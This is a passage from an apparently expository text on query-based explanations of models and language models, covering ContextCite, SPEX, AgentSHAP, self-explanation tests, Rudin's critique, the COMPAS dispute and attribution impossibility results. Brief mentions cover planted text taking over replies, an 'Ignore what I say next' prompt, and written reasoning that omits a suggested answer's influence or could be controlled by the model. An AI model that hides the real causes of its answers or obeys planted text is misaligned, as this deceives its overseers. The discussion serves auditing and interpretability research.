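If the interface reports probabilities, the lender does not need a second reply. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) keeps the model's original reply, removes some sentences from the prompt, and computes how probable the same reply would then have been. The model generates no new text, so random differences between replies don't affect the score.

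If the interface returns only text, the lender has to compare the wording. TokenSHAP measures how many words two replies share, with more weight on rare words. This can go badly wrong. Compare "The loan is approved" with two other replies, counting every word equally:

| Other reply | Same decision? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The loan is not approved | No | 0.89 |
| We can lend you the money | Yes | 0.20 |

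Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, handle paraphrases better. But a single similarity score still reflects tone, length and detail as well as the decision.

It is often better to make the model choose from a list. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model. They described a British person and recent price rises to the model, then asked it to pick an inflation rate. Each option stood for a number, so they could use ordinary Shapley values. Calculating these for three groups of prices required only eight versions of each prompt.

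Food and restaurant prices contributed 6.18 percentage points to the model's average answer. Weighted by their share of household spending, those price rises added only about 2.4 points to actual inflation, so the model gave food too much weight, as people tend to do. Energy contributed 2.79 points, more than the 1.74 when the economists changed energy prices alone, because high food and energy prices reinforced each other.

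The lender could likewise ask the model to answer only "approve" or "refuse". The explanation would then apply to that one-word answer, which might differ from the decision the model would reach in a longer reply.

Random variation remains a problem whenever the model writes new text. If a reply's score has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the difference between two single replies has a standard deviation of 0.14. Averaging ten runs of each prompt reduces this to 0.045 but takes ten times as many queries. When a method already averages over many combinations, extra queries are usually better used on new combinations than on repeats.

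Users can also lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Anesti and colleagues set it to 0 when computing Shapley values. At a high temperature, the model's answers had matched the overall pattern of human survey responses more closely, but some were invalid.

### From a million queries to 32

Explaining a single reply by trying every combination of kept and deleted sentences in a 20-sentence letter would take 2^20, or 1,048,576, queries. At one cent per query, this would cost over $10,000, and at one second each it would take 12 days.

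The alternative that needs the fewest queries is to delete one sentence at a time, which takes 20. This fails when two sentences make the same point. If the applicant mentions a permanent job twice, deleting either mention doesn't change the model's output, so both appear irrelevant.

Random combinations avoid this problem. TokenSHAP uses single deletions and a random sample of other combinations, and scores each word by the average similarity with it minus the average similarity without it. Horovicz and Goldshmidt call the result a Shapley value, but their formula weights all combinations equally and Shapley's does not. If a reply requires three words to all be present, the formula with every combination included gives each word 1/4 before rescaling, while the Shapley value is 1/3.

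ContextCite needs far fewer queries because it assumes that only a few sentences matter. It fits

log [ p / (1 − p) ] ≈ b + w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ... + wd·vd

where p is the probability of the original reply and each v is 1 if the sentence stays in and 0 if it is missing. The weights w are the attributions. As in LIME, the lasso sets most of them to zero. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random combinations were enough to find the two that produced the reply. Ordinary least squares could not even determine 98 separate weights from 32 results.

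Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small open models that answered questions and summarized news. With 32 combinations, it matched or beat every alternative they tried, including deleting each sentence in turn and two methods that use the model's internals. One of those two, based on attention weights, came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

ContextCite looks for the sentences that caused a statement, which may not support it. Suppose an applicant writes "I was late with one payment in 2019" and the model's reply states that the applicant is behind on payments. A search for supporting evidence should find nothing, while ContextCite should point to the applicant's sentence, which led to the error. ContextCite can also expose hidden instructions. In tests where text was planted to take over the reply, it ranked that text first more than 95% of the time.

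### Words that work together

Explanation methods that give each word a single score are as misleading for "never fails" as they were for "not bad". Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPEX* that these methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores in "Her acting never fails to impress", although the positive effect comes from the two words together.

SPEX describes the model's output as a sum of terms for single words and groups of words. Each term is added or subtracted depending on whether the number of its words that are missing is even or odd. The centred version of the loan model, 0.475 ± 0.225 ± 0.125 ± 0.075, has this form, and its last term is for the pair.

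A text with 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so SPEX cannot test them one by one. It assumes that only a few terms are large and chooses its deletions using an error-correcting code, the kind of code that lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy line. Each large term then leaves a recognisable pattern of plus and minus signs in the outputs, and a decoder works out which words produced it. With the settings in the study, the number of queries is roughly

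3 · 2^8 · 5 · log2(n)

That is about 16,600 for 20 units and 38,000 for 1,000 units, so the number is high even for short texts but grows very slowly with length.

SPEX predicted the model's outputs for altered texts up to 20% better than methods that assign one number to each word. Kang and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it is fidelity in the sense used here, meaning how well a surrogate matches the model's outputs.

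*ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor to SPEX, first fits boosted trees to the model's outputs and relies on large interactions tending to build on smaller ones. According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), it does about as well as SPEX with a tenth of the queries. The review's objection is that people still find complicated combinations of words hard to interpret. In one test, SPEX's results agreed with passages that human annotators had marked as relevant, but the annotators had only listed passages, not combinations of them, so the agreement is weak evidence about the combinations.

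### Prompts that people reuse

The lender's instructions to the model are the same for every letter, so it can be worth using thousands of queries to study them. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, tried every version of a prompt ending in "3+2=". Each version could include at most one of seven instructions and any combination of ten worked examples, half of them wrong, which gave 8 × 2^10 = 8,192 prompts. They scored each prompt by dividing the probability of "5" after that prompt by its probability after the bare question.

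A regression with one weight per component explained 72% of the variation for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B. Every wrong example lowered both models' scores. "Pretend you're a math expert" made almost no difference to Mistral but lowered GPT-OSS's score by 3.06, about as much as "Ignore what I say next" did.

These weights describe average effects over all 8,192 prompts, so they can be far off for a particular prompt. For example, the bare question has a score of 1 by definition, but the fitted equations give it 1.60 for Mistral and 3.32 for GPT-OSS.

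Both models are open, so the researchers could read the probability of "5". For closed models, they suggest running each prompt several times, marking each answer right or wrong, and fitting a logistic regression, but they did not test this.

### An agent's tools

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a calculator or a web search. A log shows which tools it called but not whether they affected the reply. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) runs the agent with different sets of tools and uses embeddings to compare each reply with the original.

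Eight tools can form 256 possible sets. AgentSHAP removes each tool once and tries half of the remaining sets, which takes about 130 runs. With 20 tools, the same rule would require about 524,000 runs, because the number of sets doubles with each added tool. Using a fixed number of samples would avoid this growth but give less precise values.

In tests with GPT-4o-mini, removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the reply's similarity to the original by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. The scores themselves come from removing tools and measuring similarity, so this result is only limited support for them. A better test added four irrelevant tools, including an alarm and a music player, and the expected tool ranked first for six of seven prompts.

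The scores were also noisy. For "Calculate (5+6)*3", with only three tools available, the calculator's score ranged from 0.74 to 0.98 over three runs. AgentSHAP does not measure the order of the calls or the added effect of using two tools together.

### A surrogate that explains without queries

All these methods need new queries for every reply they explain. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes all its queries in advance. It collects prompts and replies from a model and trains a network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. A second, smaller network then learns which sentences in the prompt make a given sentence of the reply fit the prompt. After training, the second network explains new replies without querying the original model.

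Training the surrogate takes 20,000 queries. The version of LIME in the same study uses up to 1,000 queries per prompt, so the surrogate can take fewer in total after 20 prompts. However, each surrogate in the study is specific to one task, and a lender who switched models would have to train a new one.

| Method | Queries to explain one reply to a 20-sentence prompt |
|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,048,576 |
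| Half of all combinations | about 524,000 |
| SPEX | about 16,600 |
| ProxySPEX, at a tenth of that | about 1,700 |
| LIME with a cap | 1,000 |
| Sparse regression, smallest setting | 32 |
| Deleting each sentence once | 20 |
| Trained surrogate | 0, after 20,000 for training |

The surrogate learns mainly from ordinary letters and replies, so the problem of x3 recurs. If applicants with permanent jobs always mention their pension too, we cannot tell from these data which sentence the model uses. Rezaee and colleagues describe an optional step that queries the model with shortened prompts, which could help, but they present their method as observational, not causal.

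One example shows how hard the results are to judge. A user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added "Explain like I'm five". For one sentence of a reply about boxes of cookies, the surrogate assigned 82% of the credit to the request for a simple explanation. GPT-4o-mini, asked to rate the same sentences, assigned 0% to that request and 70% to the question. Either result could be right, and only another query could show which one is.

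*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shortcut for models that also take images, a network trained to predict Shapley values 187 times faster than KernelSHAP computes them. The network uses the model's hidden states, so it is model-oriented and can't help someone who can only send queries.

### Asking the model why

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the simpler method of asking the model which parts of the prompt mattered. They inserted random words into prompts and compared the average importance of the real words with that of the inserted ones. The difference was 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 for ratings, 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.017 for random ratings. The test was noisy, since random ratings should give a difference near zero, but it provides no evidence that asking the model works.

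Rezaee and colleagues ran a more detailed test. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, wrote short biographies from lists of facts. Each method then picked the facts behind one sentence of a biography. The researchers ran the model again with only those facts, and once more with those facts missing:

gap = how well the sentence survives with only those facts − how well it survives without them

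The old sentence's survival was measured in three ways: whether the new text implies it, how similar the closest sentence in the new text is to it, and how probable it becomes. Larger gaps are better.

| Who picks the facts | Llama: implied | Llama: similar | Llama: probable | Gemma: implied | Gemma: similar | Gemma: probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 | 0.289 | −0.065 | 0.014 |
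| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.240 | 0.037 | 0.225 |
| Trained surrogate | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.204 |
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 | −0.283 | −0.152 | −0.130 |

The models' own explanations beat random choice in every column, but Gemini, which had no access to either model's internals, did better in five of the six. Any special insight the models had into their own processing rarely helped them here. The exception is Gemma, which got the best score in the "implied" column, the measure the researchers trust most.

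This evidence has limits. Gemini is a stronger model and may be better at the task, and newer models may explain themselves better than these two small ones. The gap may also favour methods that pick more facts, since a long selection preserves more of the prompt. And copying facts into a biography is an easy case, because a simple search for matching words scored 0.725 in both "probable" columns, far above every method in the table.

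A model's explanation of its own answer may be unreliable because it is another output, generated in response to another prompt. Kang and colleagues note that such rationalisations have the same limitations as any other text the model writes.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more promising, because it becomes part of the model's input and can therefore influence the answer. This reasoning can still leave out what matters most to the answer, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer.

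Users can check for such omissions without access to the model's internals. The lender, for example, could add "My colleague thinks we should refuse" to a prompt. If the decision reliably changes and the reasoning never mentions the colleague, the reasoning has omitted a cause of the decision.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. If a model could solve a hard problem without writing out the steps, or could control what those steps show, the lender would have less to check.

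A model's stated reason is still an easily obtained hypothesis to test. If the stated reason for refusing an applicant is debt, the lender can change the sentence about debt and query the model several more times. If the model then approved the applicant, that would confirm that the debt mattered. Repeated refusals would not rule it out, because the applicant might also lack a stable income, in which case the lender would have to change both sentences to see the effect of either.

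## How far the explanations can be relied on

A lender who has doubts about an explanation can test it with more queries, but an applicant or a judge usually has to take it as given. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions nobody should rely on explanations of a black box, whichever post-hoc strategy produced them. The argument has three steps:

1. An explanation that matched the model completely could replace it, so nobody would need the black box.
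2. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
3. People who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them, or the model.

### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

The first step holds only for surrogates that give an output for every input. The rule extracted from the small loan network, "approve if stable income and low debt", matches all the network's decisions, so the lender could replace the network with the rule. The partial statement "the lender refuses everyone with high debt" is true of f without exception, but it cannot replace f because it gives no decision for applicants with low debt.

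The second step fails for partial statements for the same reason. It does hold for a global surrogate that is simpler than the model, but defenders of such surrogates reply that some error is acceptable. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) points out that scientists have never demanded strict fidelity to the truth. The ideal gas law ignores the attraction between molecules, and physicists still learn from it. *SIDEs* contrasts the law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, in which a simplification attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to highways.

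Whether a simplification does harm depends on the question. The weighted sum closest to the loan model gets every decision right, even though each score is off by 0.075, so it is good enough for predicting decisions. But it would mislead anyone who asks whether low debt helps some applicants more than others.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, adds that transparent models are approximations too, since they simplify the world. This comparison overlooks that a refused loan applicant wants to know why they were refused. A transparent model can be wrong about who will repay, but reading it still gives the actual reason for the refusal, whereas a surrogate can be wrong about both repayment and the reason.

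Oh's main example is more convincing. Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue, and used attention and attribution methods to see what the networks relied on. The results pointed to fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin. The researchers then measured the distances and found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in patients with diabetes, so the finding no longer depended on the explanation being right. Applicants rarely have such an independent check.

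For the third step, Rudin imagines a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time, so a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Anyone who can run both can discard the explanations for cases where they disagree. This doesn't solve the problem of the x3 rule, which matches every past decision but uses the wrong feature. Rudin considers this problem more important and proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

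Rudin's objection is weakest against local claims that people can check directly. For example, checking "you would have been approved with low debt" takes one query. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, still prefer readable models where they are feasible, but accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for language models.

### The COMPAS dispute

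The argument about matching outputs had already mattered in a real case. In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, analysed the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It compared how often the scores were wrong for black and white defendants, and fitted a logistic regression that predicted the scores from race, age, criminal history and other features. Race had a large coefficient, so ProPublica concluded that being black raised a defendant's score even when the other features were equal.

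Northpointe, which created COMPAS, rejected the claims of bias. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) cites three published analyses to support its statement that ProPublica's findings "were not validated". In one of them, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), Rudin, Wang and Coker repeated the regression on slightly different data and also found a large, statistically significant coefficient for race. They object to what ProPublica inferred from the coefficient.

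The regression assumed that each additional year of age has the same effect. If the real effect is curved, race can pick up the difference. Suppose a score depends only on age and is 10 at age 20, 3 at age 40 and 2 at age 60. Group A has two people aged 20 and one aged 40, and group B has two aged 40 and one aged 60. The weighted sum with the smallest squared error is

score = 12 − 0.2·age + 1 (if in group A)

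Members of group A seem to get an extra point for their group, although the score does not use group membership. The extra point disappears if the formula allows a nonlinear effect of age.

To find out whether COMPAS treats age this way, Rudin and colleagues used Northpointe's description of it as a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the score. If that description were right, people with no criminal history would have the lowest scores for their age, and those scores would lie on a straight line when plotted against age. In the data, the lowest scores instead fell by about 0.056 points per year up to age 33, 0.032 up to age 50 and 0.021 after that. Black defendants in the data were also younger on average than white defendants, as in the example.

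The researchers then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder, both with and without race as an input. The table shows the typical error for the general COMPAS score.

| Method | Error with race | Error without race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.562 | 0.572 |
| Random forest | 0.524 | 0.533 |
| Boosted trees | 0.506 | 0.520 |
| Support vector machine | 0.514 | 0.522 |

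They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. Adding race brings an improvement of only 1.5–3%, but the improvement appears for all four methods, and does so again on the separate score for violent crime.

This conclusion has the same weakness as ProPublica's. COMPAS could still depend on race, or on answers that stand in for it, even though a model without race predicts its scores almost as well. The researchers had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education. One is about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, and the answer could easily be related to race. Criminal history also explained surprisingly little of the score after the researchers subtracted the effect of age, so a large part of the score is unaccounted for. They call their result a hypothesis that only the designers of COMPAS can verify.

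ProPublica's comparison of error rates is a separate matter because it concerns outcomes, regardless of which features produced them. Rudin and colleagues criticise the comparison on other grounds. They show that a model based on age alone is equally unfair by that measure.

In the dispute over whether COMPAS uses race, one fitted model used race, another did not, and both predicted the COMPAS scores about equally well. Matching the scores therefore could not show which features COMPAS uses. The COMPAS formula would settle the question, and so might queries that change one answer and hold the others fixed, but ProPublica had only the scores of past defendants. Neither is necessary for the short CORELS rule list that matches COMPAS in accuracy, because anyone can read the list and see that it does not include race.

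### What an attribution leaves open

Even with query access to the model and exact arithmetic, an attribution can still fail to answer the question people use it for. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for a class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients.

Suppose a lender's score depends only on income. An applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline is someone who earns $30,000. The table shows three possible models.

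| Model | Score at $30,000 | Score at $45,000 | Score at $50,000 | Score at $55,000 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Levels off | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Turns down | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.2 |

With a single feature, completeness means that the attribution must equal the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. Income therefore gets 0.2 in all three models. But earning more would help the applicant under the first model, make no difference under the second and hurt the applicant under the third.

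The theorem generalises this. Take any two ways in which a model might respond to a feature near the applicant, such as rising and falling, and any test that uses only the attributions to decide between them. Let specificity be the test's lowest chance of being right over all models that respond in the first way, and sensitivity its lowest chance over all models that respond in the second. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

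Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1, so no such test can guarantee better results than guessing.

This result has a definite scope:

- It covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. LIME and plain gradients are not covered.
- The feature must take more than a few values, and the baseline must include values outside the range in question. The loan model's yes/no features are therefore exempt.
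- The model must come from a class rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks qualify, but linear models do not.

The theorem is also about the worst case, so a given attribution isn't necessarily misleading, but the attribution alone is not enough to rule that possibility out. The 0.2 in the table is still correct as a comparison of the applicant's score with the baseline's.

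*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) understates the theorem by describing it as an unsurprising result about highly complex functions with many straight pieces. None of the models in the table has more than two pieces. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient. Under their assumptions, a complete and linear attribution had the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the curves. *Sum-of-Parts* proves a separate impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that scoring groups of features avoids it.

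### Tests against known behaviour

Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 examples per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. From these measurements they determined whether raising the feature increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to answer the same two questions from attributions alone.

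| Method | Strategy | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Model-agnostic | Mostly near guessing | Near guessing |
| Integrated gradients | Model-oriented | Mostly near guessing | Near guessing |
| LIME | Model-agnostic | Sometimes much better | Near guessing |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Model-oriented | Sometimes much better | Near guessing |

The more successful methods, LIME and the two based on plain gradients, describe how the network behaves close to the input, which is what both questions were about. SHAP and integrated gradients compare the input with a baseline that may be far away, and they would probably have done better on a test with questions about the baseline. How well a method did was not determined by whether it reads the network's internals.

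Other tests don't rank the two post-hoc strategies consistently either. AttnLRP beat KernelSHAP on images, but for language models ContextCite did at least as well as two methods that use internals. Access to internals makes more methods possible and many of them faster, but a method with that access can still explain a model poorly, as the randomization tests showed for guided backpropagation.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model about it directly. Suppose a user wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, and assume that the output never changes faster than the feature does. By their formula, five random queries would have about a 92% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.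 For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, it is roughly 20,000.

### Simple models are easier to explain

The assumption about how fast the output can change matters because it is extra knowledge about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study how much of this knowledge an explanation needs. They start with all the models that the user considers possible and keep those that give the applicant's score. Of these, they then keep only the ones that would also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step narrows down the possible outputs for other, randomly chosen cases.

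Without limits on the model's complexity, common explanations fail this test. A user who knows only that the model is a smooth function cannot use its gradient at one applicant to conclude anything certain about another, however similar. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth because they are averages, and a deep enough tree can treat a few applicants differently without changing them. An anchor with 95% precision has a similar problem, since any particular applicant might be among the other 5%. Collecting explanations for any finite number of applicants does not help.

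The same explanations become informative when the user knows that the model is simple in a relevant way, such as having a gradient that changes slowly. Suppose an applicant scores 0.57 and the gradient is 0.01 per thousand dollars of income. If the gradient can change by at most 0.001 with each thousand dollars, then $5,000 more income raises the score by 0.05, give or take 0.0125. The new score is at least 0.6075, which guarantees approval. Without the limit on how quickly the gradient changes, the current score and gradient would not guarantee approval at the higher income.

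Günther and colleagues conjecture that useful local explanations for every input exist only if the model is already simple, and they regard their theorems as proof of one version of this for tabular data. This supports part of Rudin's position, but a neural network whose output changes slowly could count as simple in this sense even if nobody can follow its calculations. A provider could therefore make explanations more reliable by publishing guaranteed limits on how the model behaves.

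### Checking a provider's explanations

A provider who controls both the model and the explanation procedure can deliberately make query-based explanations misleading. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) therefore ask how much data an outsider needs to check these explanations.

In this setting, each explanation consists of a region around an applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. Anchors have this form, and LIME and gradient explanations have it approximately. The auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with the model's decision and the provider's explanation, and uses it to estimate the share of explanations whose rule disagrees with the model too often within its region.

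To check a rule, the auditor needs other cases that fall in the same region. If λ is the share of all cases that the smallest region covers, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to

1 / λ

The anchor "stable income and low debt" covers 25% of the loan applicants, so 400 random cases would include about 100 that test it. If a region covers one case in a million, it takes 100 million cases to get the same number.

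Regions can easily be that small when a model has many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a simple example where the data lie on three nested spheres and the model assigns the middle one a different class. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation in d dimensions is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 features, that upper limit is less than one case in a billion.

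The lower bound shows that for some models and explanations, no auditor can succeed with less data. Other audits may need less. The bound also assumes that the auditor cannot choose the cases. It does not apply to an auditor who can submit made-up applicants, because that auditor could place them all inside one region. The analysis does not cover Shapley values because they don't come with a region or a rule. Passing the audit would not be enough to establish trust, since a rule can match the model's decisions and still be misleading in other ways.

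The bound is about checking explanations, while *XAudit* (2022) studies using explanations to check a model. In its experiments, explanations considerably reduced the number of queries. It leaves the case of incorrect explanations to future work.

### When methods disagree

Someone who cannot audit an explanation might compare it with one from another method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanations at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one said that raw values from different methods are not comparable, and they instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

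The loan model shows why the values differ. For the applicant with both advantages, a stable income has received three scores:

| Method | Score for income | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.6 | How fast does the score change with income at this applicant? |
| LIME | 0.54 | Which weighted sum fits best among similar applicants? |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | What is income's share of the difference from an applicant with neither advantage? |

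All three methods rank income above debt here, but the order can change for other applicants. For the refused applicant with a stable income and high debt, the gradient is 0.3 for income and 0.4 for debt, so debt comes first. The Shapley values are 0.3 for income and 0 for debt, because the baseline applicant also has high debt. Neither ranking is wrong, because the gradient helps an applicant who wants a higher score, while the Shapley values explain why this score is above the baseline.

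Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement between six explanation methods on two tabular datasets, one set of news texts and one set of images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, the methods agreed most on which features were in the top five. But there were only seven features, and two random choices of five would share about 71% on average, so this overlap doesn't show strong agreement. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of all seven features were negatively correlated for several defendants. On the news texts, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

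The disagreements partly matched differences in what the methods measure. On tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients around the input. Gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, which multiplies gradients by the input's distance from a baseline. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, although all four use gradients. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both worked with the same large patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

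Explanations can disagree because the methods answer different questions, but also because some methods are inaccurate. Few people have a way to tell which is the case. Among 14 participants in a second study who had met disagreements at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring fidelity. When the researchers showed participants conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions, about a third of the reasons they gave for choosing one were that it matched their intuition. Choosing explanations this way tends to hide the surprising behaviour in a model that people most need to discover.

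Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that the explanations are correct either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement to a network's training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods agree. Such a network could mislead an auditor who treats agreement as independent confirmation.

### Do explanations help people?

An explanation can be correct and still not help its reader, and Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring argue that an imperfect one can help. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), they point out that people rely on human experts whose stated reasons often differ from how they reached their judgment. The studies they cite, by both defenders and critics, point in different directions:

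| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues (2024) | Radiologists working with an AI found lung lesions with 4.7 percentage points higher accuracy when they also saw saliency maps |
| Wang and Yin (2021) | Explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) | Explanations reduced overreliance on AI in some cases |
| Vered and colleagues (2023) | Explanations did not reduce overreliance, and sometimes increased it |
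| Jesus and colleagues (2021) | People and AI sometimes performed worse together with explanations than without |
| Eiband and colleagues (2019) | Empty explanations produced about as much reported trust as real ones |

The radiology result is encouraging because the control group also had the AI's predictions, so the difference comes from the maps. According to Hatherley and colleagues, the radiologists became better at following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones. This shows that saliency maps can help experts who can judge the image for themselves, but not that the maps were faithful. A loan applicant has nothing comparable to the image to look at.

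Readable models don't guarantee better results. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. This limits what can be concluded from the pneumonia case, where doctors found the asthma error by reading the model. Those doctors knew the subject and were looking for errors, whereas other readers may simply assume that a tidy formula is right.

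Predicting a model and correcting it are also different skills, and a method can improve one without the other. In the earlier test of anchors, students predicted a model's outputs very accurately whenever they gave an answer, but nobody asked them whether those outputs were right. Even an applicant who understood the lender's rule perfectly could not tell from it whether the rule was fair or the recorded debt was correct.

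Researchers seldom run user studies of explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. The figures are approximate because the model's classifications matched the researchers' on 88% of a small sample.

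They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Almost a quarter had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful or assumed they were, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, about three quarters said the explanations had helped at least moderately. But people also report trusting empty explanations, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

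## When a model-agnostic strategy is necessary

An outside auditor who can only submit test applications has to accept the limits of query-based evidence. The lender that owns the model usually has other options, because it can examine the model's internals or replace the model altogether. A model-agnostic strategy is strictly necessary only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The explanation has to be about the existing model, so building a readable one would not solve the problem.
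2. The model's internals are out of reach, or no method can use them.

Auditors and applicants cannot replace a lender's model with a transparent one. The lender can switch to a short rule list, but the list won't explain why last year's model refused someone. For some tasks, such as reading letters, there may be no transparent model that is accurate enough.

Whether internals are out of reach depends on who is asking, so the same model can call for different strategies.

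A model-agnostic strategy may not work even when both conditions are met, because most of its methods need to run the model on new inputs. ProPublica, for example, could not run COMPAS on made-up people.

### Four cases

An outside auditor of a proprietary score needs a model-agnostic strategy because the auditor cannot replace the score and the company keeps the formula secret. If the company lets the auditor submit test cases, the auditor can search for counterfactuals or estimate Shapley values.

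New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, normally from historical data. The rules allow made-up test data only when there is too little historical data. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. This ratio shows a gap but doesn't identify the feature that causes it. To find that feature, the auditor would have to change an applicant's answers one at a time and rerun the tool after each change.

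A firm that builds a loan assistant on a closed language model is in a different position, because it chose that model. Before launch, it could avoid the model-agnostic strategy by using an open model, downloading the weights and tracing the model's answers with gradients or patching. After a customer disputes a reply, the firm can no longer change which model wrote it, so it can only use the model-agnostic strategy, varying the prompt and querying the model again.

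Pipelines are harder to classify. Suppose one vendor's network takes scanned bank statements and returns the probability that an applicant's income is stable. The lender's rule sets x1 to 1 if that probability is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. A second vendor supplies x2, and the loan formula calculates the score. An applicant with low debt and a probability of 0.48 gets x1 = 0 and a score of 0.3, so the lender refuses the loan.

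Gradients cannot explain this refusal, even if both vendors open their models. Raising the probability from 0.48 to 0.49 does not change the score, so the gradient of the score is zero. The lender could instead query the whole pipeline with edited bank statements and find that a slightly more regular salary raises the score to 0.9. However, it can see from its own rule that the applicant missed the cut-off by 0.02, so queries are necessary only for the parts the lender cannot read.

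An outsider who can only query a pipeline would not know where one part ends and the next begins. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that someone with only query access also can't see filters placed before or after a model. A refusal that seems to come from a language model may come from a filter that blocked the input before it reached the model.

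A new architecture without explanation tools is the weakest of the four cases. If the new model is a neural network, its owner can usually compute gradients, because training needs them, and can copy activations from one run into another. Integrated gradients therefore works on most new networks from the start, although the results may be poor until researchers adapt the method, as they had to adapt relevance propagation to transformers. Queries are strictly necessary only if the model has no usable gradients or other internal structure that a method can use. Even then, they may be necessary only until somebody writes the missing tool.

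### Five reasons to prefer queries

Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, recommended model-agnostic methods much more widely. Their paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* gives five arguments for separating the explanation from the model.

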